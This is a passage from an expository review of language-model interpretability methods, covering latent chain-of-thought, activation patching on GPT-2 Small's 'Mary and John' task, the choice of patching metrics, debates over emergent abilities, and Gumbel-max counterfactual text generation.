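Hao and colleagues suggest that a hidden state can represent several reasoning paths at once, while a written token commits the model to one. This would explain why Coconut did better on ProsQA, which involves searching, and worse on arithmetic, where writing down exact intermediate results helps. But later tests found that Coconut models often reach the same answers on logical problems without any of the hidden reasoning steps, so the gain on ProsQA may come partly from the training.

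The hidden steps aren't text, so we can't read them to find out which ones the answer depends on or whether competing answers stay open. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead investigates these questions by altering individual steps in Coconut and a similar system, CODI. Resampling wouldn't help either, because the steps involve no random draw. Every run from the same prompt passes through the same hidden states until the model starts to write.

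## Tracing an output to causes inside the model

Resampling from a point in a transcript can show which sentences changed an answer, but not which parts of the network did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, often begin with a prompt whose answer is a single token. The best-known example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

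Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study GPT-2 Small. That model has 144 attention heads, units that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers found 26 that are responsible for most of the model's performance on sentences of this kind. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and raises its logit. Two more heads hinder the task by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

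How well GPT-2 Small does on such sentences depends on how success is measured. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the right name was more probable than the other name 99.3% of the time, but its probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92% under greedy decoding. The test sentences weren't identical, but the larger difference is in what was measured, since "Mary" can be much more probable than "John" and still less probable than "the".

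### Swapping one internal value

The main tool for finding such heads is activation patching, which replaces one internal value with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the network. In the first, the program runs the model on the original sentence and stores the output of every head. The second uses a changed sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". The third repeats the second, but the program replaces one head's output with its output from the first run. If the probability shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries information that matters to the choice. The experimenter then repeats the third run for each of the other heads.

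Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a value from the changed sentence into the original one. The two directions can identify different heads. If either of two heads would be enough to produce "Mary", restoring one helps, but disrupting one has no effect. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

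### Four measures of one change

A patching result depends on which output the experimenter measures. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next tokens, and patching one head lowers the logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John") from 2 to 0.5.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token chosen by greedy decoding | Mary | Mary |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.88 | 0.62 |
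| Logit difference | 2 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from the original distribution | 0 | 0.17 nats |

Judging by the greedy token alone, the head does nothing, although sampling would now produce "Mary" much less often.

The effect of the same loss of 1.5 on probability depends on the starting value. A fall from 8 to 6.5 lowers the probability of "Mary" by about a tenth of a percentage point, while a fall from 0.5 to −1 lowers it by 35 points and makes "John" the greedy choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

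When measures disagree, researchers trust the logit difference most, because each head adds its output to a running total, and each logit is nearly a weighted sum of that total's components. A head can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it can't reliably add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the size of that change depends on what all the other heads have added.

Scoring by the top token also gives no credit to heads that change that token only in combination. Suppose "John" leads "Mary" by 1.8 in the changed sentence, and restoring any one of four heads moves the difference by 0.5 towards "Mary". Restoring a single head doesn't change the top token, so each head scores zero, although restoring all four would change it.

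The logit difference also misses some effects. A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged, even if that head is the reason the model writes a name instead of "the". This helps when explaining why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", but it can hide part of why the model wrote "Mary" at all. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, adding a sentence that repeated the name "John" raised the average probability of the right name from 49% to 59%, while the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64.

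A patch that damages the network can also look like a partial success. If the logit difference is 2 for the original sentence and −2 for the changed one, where "John" leads, a patch that breaks the network and makes the two names equally likely moves the difference from −2 to 0. This looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the probability of each answer separately. The KL divergence covers the whole distribution, so it registers the effect of the head that favours all names, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

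### When the measure changes the finding

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these differences matter. They patched every head of GPT-2 Small over 500 sentences of the Mary and John kind, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, they missed one of the two heads that work against the task. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the changed sentences, so no head could lower it by more than that. This head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed to count as found. They did find the head when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor, and when they used the KL divergence.

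In another test, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They then missed both of the opposing heads when they measured probability, but still found them when they measured the logit difference.

They also re-examined an influential claim that the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, mainly at the last token of the subject. When they disrupted the prompt by naming another landmark, patching the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle ones as measured by probability, and 1.22 times as measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

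The result also depends on how heads are disabled. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends setting the heads outside the group being tested to zero to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. To isolate the choice between the names, it recommends setting those heads to their average values, which preserves the information that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues used averages and found that their 26 heads alone kept 87% of the original logit difference, a result about the choice between two names.

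### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The logit difference is still a common choice, often with a second measure as a check. Mueller and colleagues use it in their benchmark, which includes 40,000 sentences like the Mary and John one, but they say that no measure is perfect and that "the metric defines the task". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses it as its main measure and reports similar results with a form of KL divergence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports it alongside the share of trials in which the top token changed.

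Some experiments need a different measure. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) compared whole distributions because its model passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so scoring by the right answer would have been unstable. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) measured the effect on a longer text. It took a correct and an incorrect run from the same prompt, copied a hidden state from one into the other at a single step, and let the model continue writing. This is closer to what a user sees, but if the model samples its tokens, one continuation isn't enough to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of random sampling.

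*Circuit Tracing*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes a newer method that replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute and graphs the steps that lead to an output. The public software package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* starts each graph from up to ten of the most probable tokens, with a default target of 95% of the total probability. The graph therefore explains most of the distribution, regardless of which token the system later writes.

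Recent work also gives reason not to read too much into a list of heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search for the parts of five small models responsible for a copying task, using words of different frequency. The search produced 75 collections of connections that differed in structure. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models use different computations for rare and common words. The search seems to pick one of several adequate explanations.

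Patching one head at a time leaves another question open, which is whether the head would have the same effect if an earlier head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on the Mary and John heads by changing two heads separately and together. Let Y be the logit difference, with the first position in brackets for an earlier head and the second for a name mover. A zero means that the experimenters held the head at its original output, and u and v are replacement outputs. They calculated

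T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If the two effects add up, T is zero. Suppose the logit difference starts at 3, changing the name mover alone lowers it to 2, and changing the earlier head alone lowers it to 2.5. Changing both should give 1.5. If it gives 0.9 instead, T is −0.6, and changing the earlier head has increased the name mover's effect from 1 to 1.6.

In a typical run, T was only 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest single value was about 17%. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive. The experimenters fixed the name mover's output, so the test did not measure how the earlier head changes that output.

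### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A similar dispute about measurement concerns whole models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain all at once. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might come from the scoring method.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all of them are. Across four models of increasing size, the probability of each correct token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95. The chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the tenth power, or about 0.1%, 1%, 11% and 60%. On a graph, the ability seems to arrive suddenly with the two largest models. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many digits models got right in addition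 problems, they found that the number increased with model size without a jump.

Several replies reported jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a second exam-style test, C-Eval. Accuracy improved only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score showed the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

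*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition with different random seeds. It scored each model by its loss on the worst-predicted token of an answer, a measure that changes continuously. The scores still fell into separate clusters. If larger models are more likely to fall in the better cluster, the average over many seeds can rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped at the same point.

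The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported cases but not all. That seems right, and all-or-nothing scores are still useful. Someone adding two numbers needs every digit to be correct, so a model can become useful for addition quite suddenly while its probabilities improve steadily. But a jump in that score isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

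### The random number as a cause

Patching explains why a distribution changed, but a sampled token also depends on a random number. Simmons includes this number in a causal model, treating sampling as a fixed function of the distribution and the number. The prompt and the random numbers are outside inputs, and the written tokens are their effects. The user can set the prompt but can't see or set the random numbers.

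To ask what a change inside the network would have done to one particular run, the random numbers have to stay the same. The Gumbel-max form of sampling makes this convenient. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the v with the largest z(v) + ε(v), where ε(v) = −ln(−ln u(v))

Here z(v) is the logit and u(v) is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Without the noise, the rule is greedy decoding.

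Suppose the logits of "Mary" and "John" are 2 and 0, and the noise is 0.1 and 1.5. An experimenter then lowers the logit of "Mary" to 1 and keeps the noise the same.

| Logits | Total for "Mary" | Total for "John" | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Mary |
| 1 and 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | John |

In this run, lowering the logit changed the word, but "Mary" was still the more probable token, at 0.73. Greedy decoding would have written "Mary" before and after the change, and so would sampling with noise of 0.1 and 0.5. Whether a head was decisive for a written token can therefore depend on the noise in that run, even though the head's effect on the distribution is the same in every run.

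Usually nobody has recorded the noise, and the written token is only enough to infer part of it. In this example, the change lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.88 to 0.73. Lowering the logit of "Mary" can't turn a "John" into a "Mary", so the word must switch in 15% of all runs, which is 17% of the runs that produced "Mary". If we know only that the model wrote "Mary", there is thus an 83% probability that it would still have done so after the change.

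### Texts a model would have written

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extended this to whole texts. It distinguishes a counterfactual, which concerns one observed text, from an intervention, which concerns what an altered model tends to write. The algorithm first samples noise that could have produced the observed text. At each position, it draws a total for the token that appeared, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the logits to get the noise. It then runs the altered model with the same noise.

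The method can expose side effects of editing a model. Suppose an edit makes a model place the Louvre in Rome. Independent samples about volcanoes from before and after the edit would differ anyway, because sampling is random. If both samples use the same noise, the text about volcanoes should stay the same, and any difference comes from the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues found that common techniques for altering models had considerable unwanted effects of this kind.

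*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same form to changes in the text. For example, someone can ask how a story would have continued if its hero had had a different name. The method needs little more memory than ordinary generation. Later work has used such counterfactuals to study bias in models. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

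The main objection is that other kinds of noise give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, "the" and "a" have 0.25 each, and the system writes "the". In the Gumbel-max form, it would still have written "the" if someone had blocked "Mary", because "the" already had the highest total of the three.

Now suppose the system sampled by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with "Mary" assigned 0 to 0.5, "the" 0.5 to 0.75 and "a" the rest. A draw of 0.6 picks "the". With "Mary" blocked, "the" covers 0 to 0.5 and "a" covers the rest, so the same draw picks "a". Both methods produce each word with the right probability before and after the change, so no number of samples could show which of them gives the true counterfactual. The Mary and John example doesn't show this problem because the methods always agree when there are only two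 tokens.

Chatzi and colleagues favour the Gumbel-max form because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If a change raises the odds of the observed token relative to the alternatives, the token stays the same. For example, if the model wrote A when A and B had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would also have written A at 0.7 and 0.3. This fits the intuition that making something more likely shouldn't prevent it.

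Raising the observed token's probability can be a mistake, though. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always does this in the counterfactual, as it did above when "Mary" went from 73% to 83%. Suppose a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, and someone asks what it would have answered with the options in reverse order. The method still raises the probability of "B", although "B" now stands for a different answer.

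The sampling code on a particular server determines what noise is used, and an engineer who had saved the random numbers could rerun the altered model with them. But if the code samples by picking a random point on a line divided among the tokens, the result can depend on the order in which the program lists its vocabulary. That order could correctly explain why the program wrote "a" instead of "the", but it would explain nothing about language or what the network had learned.
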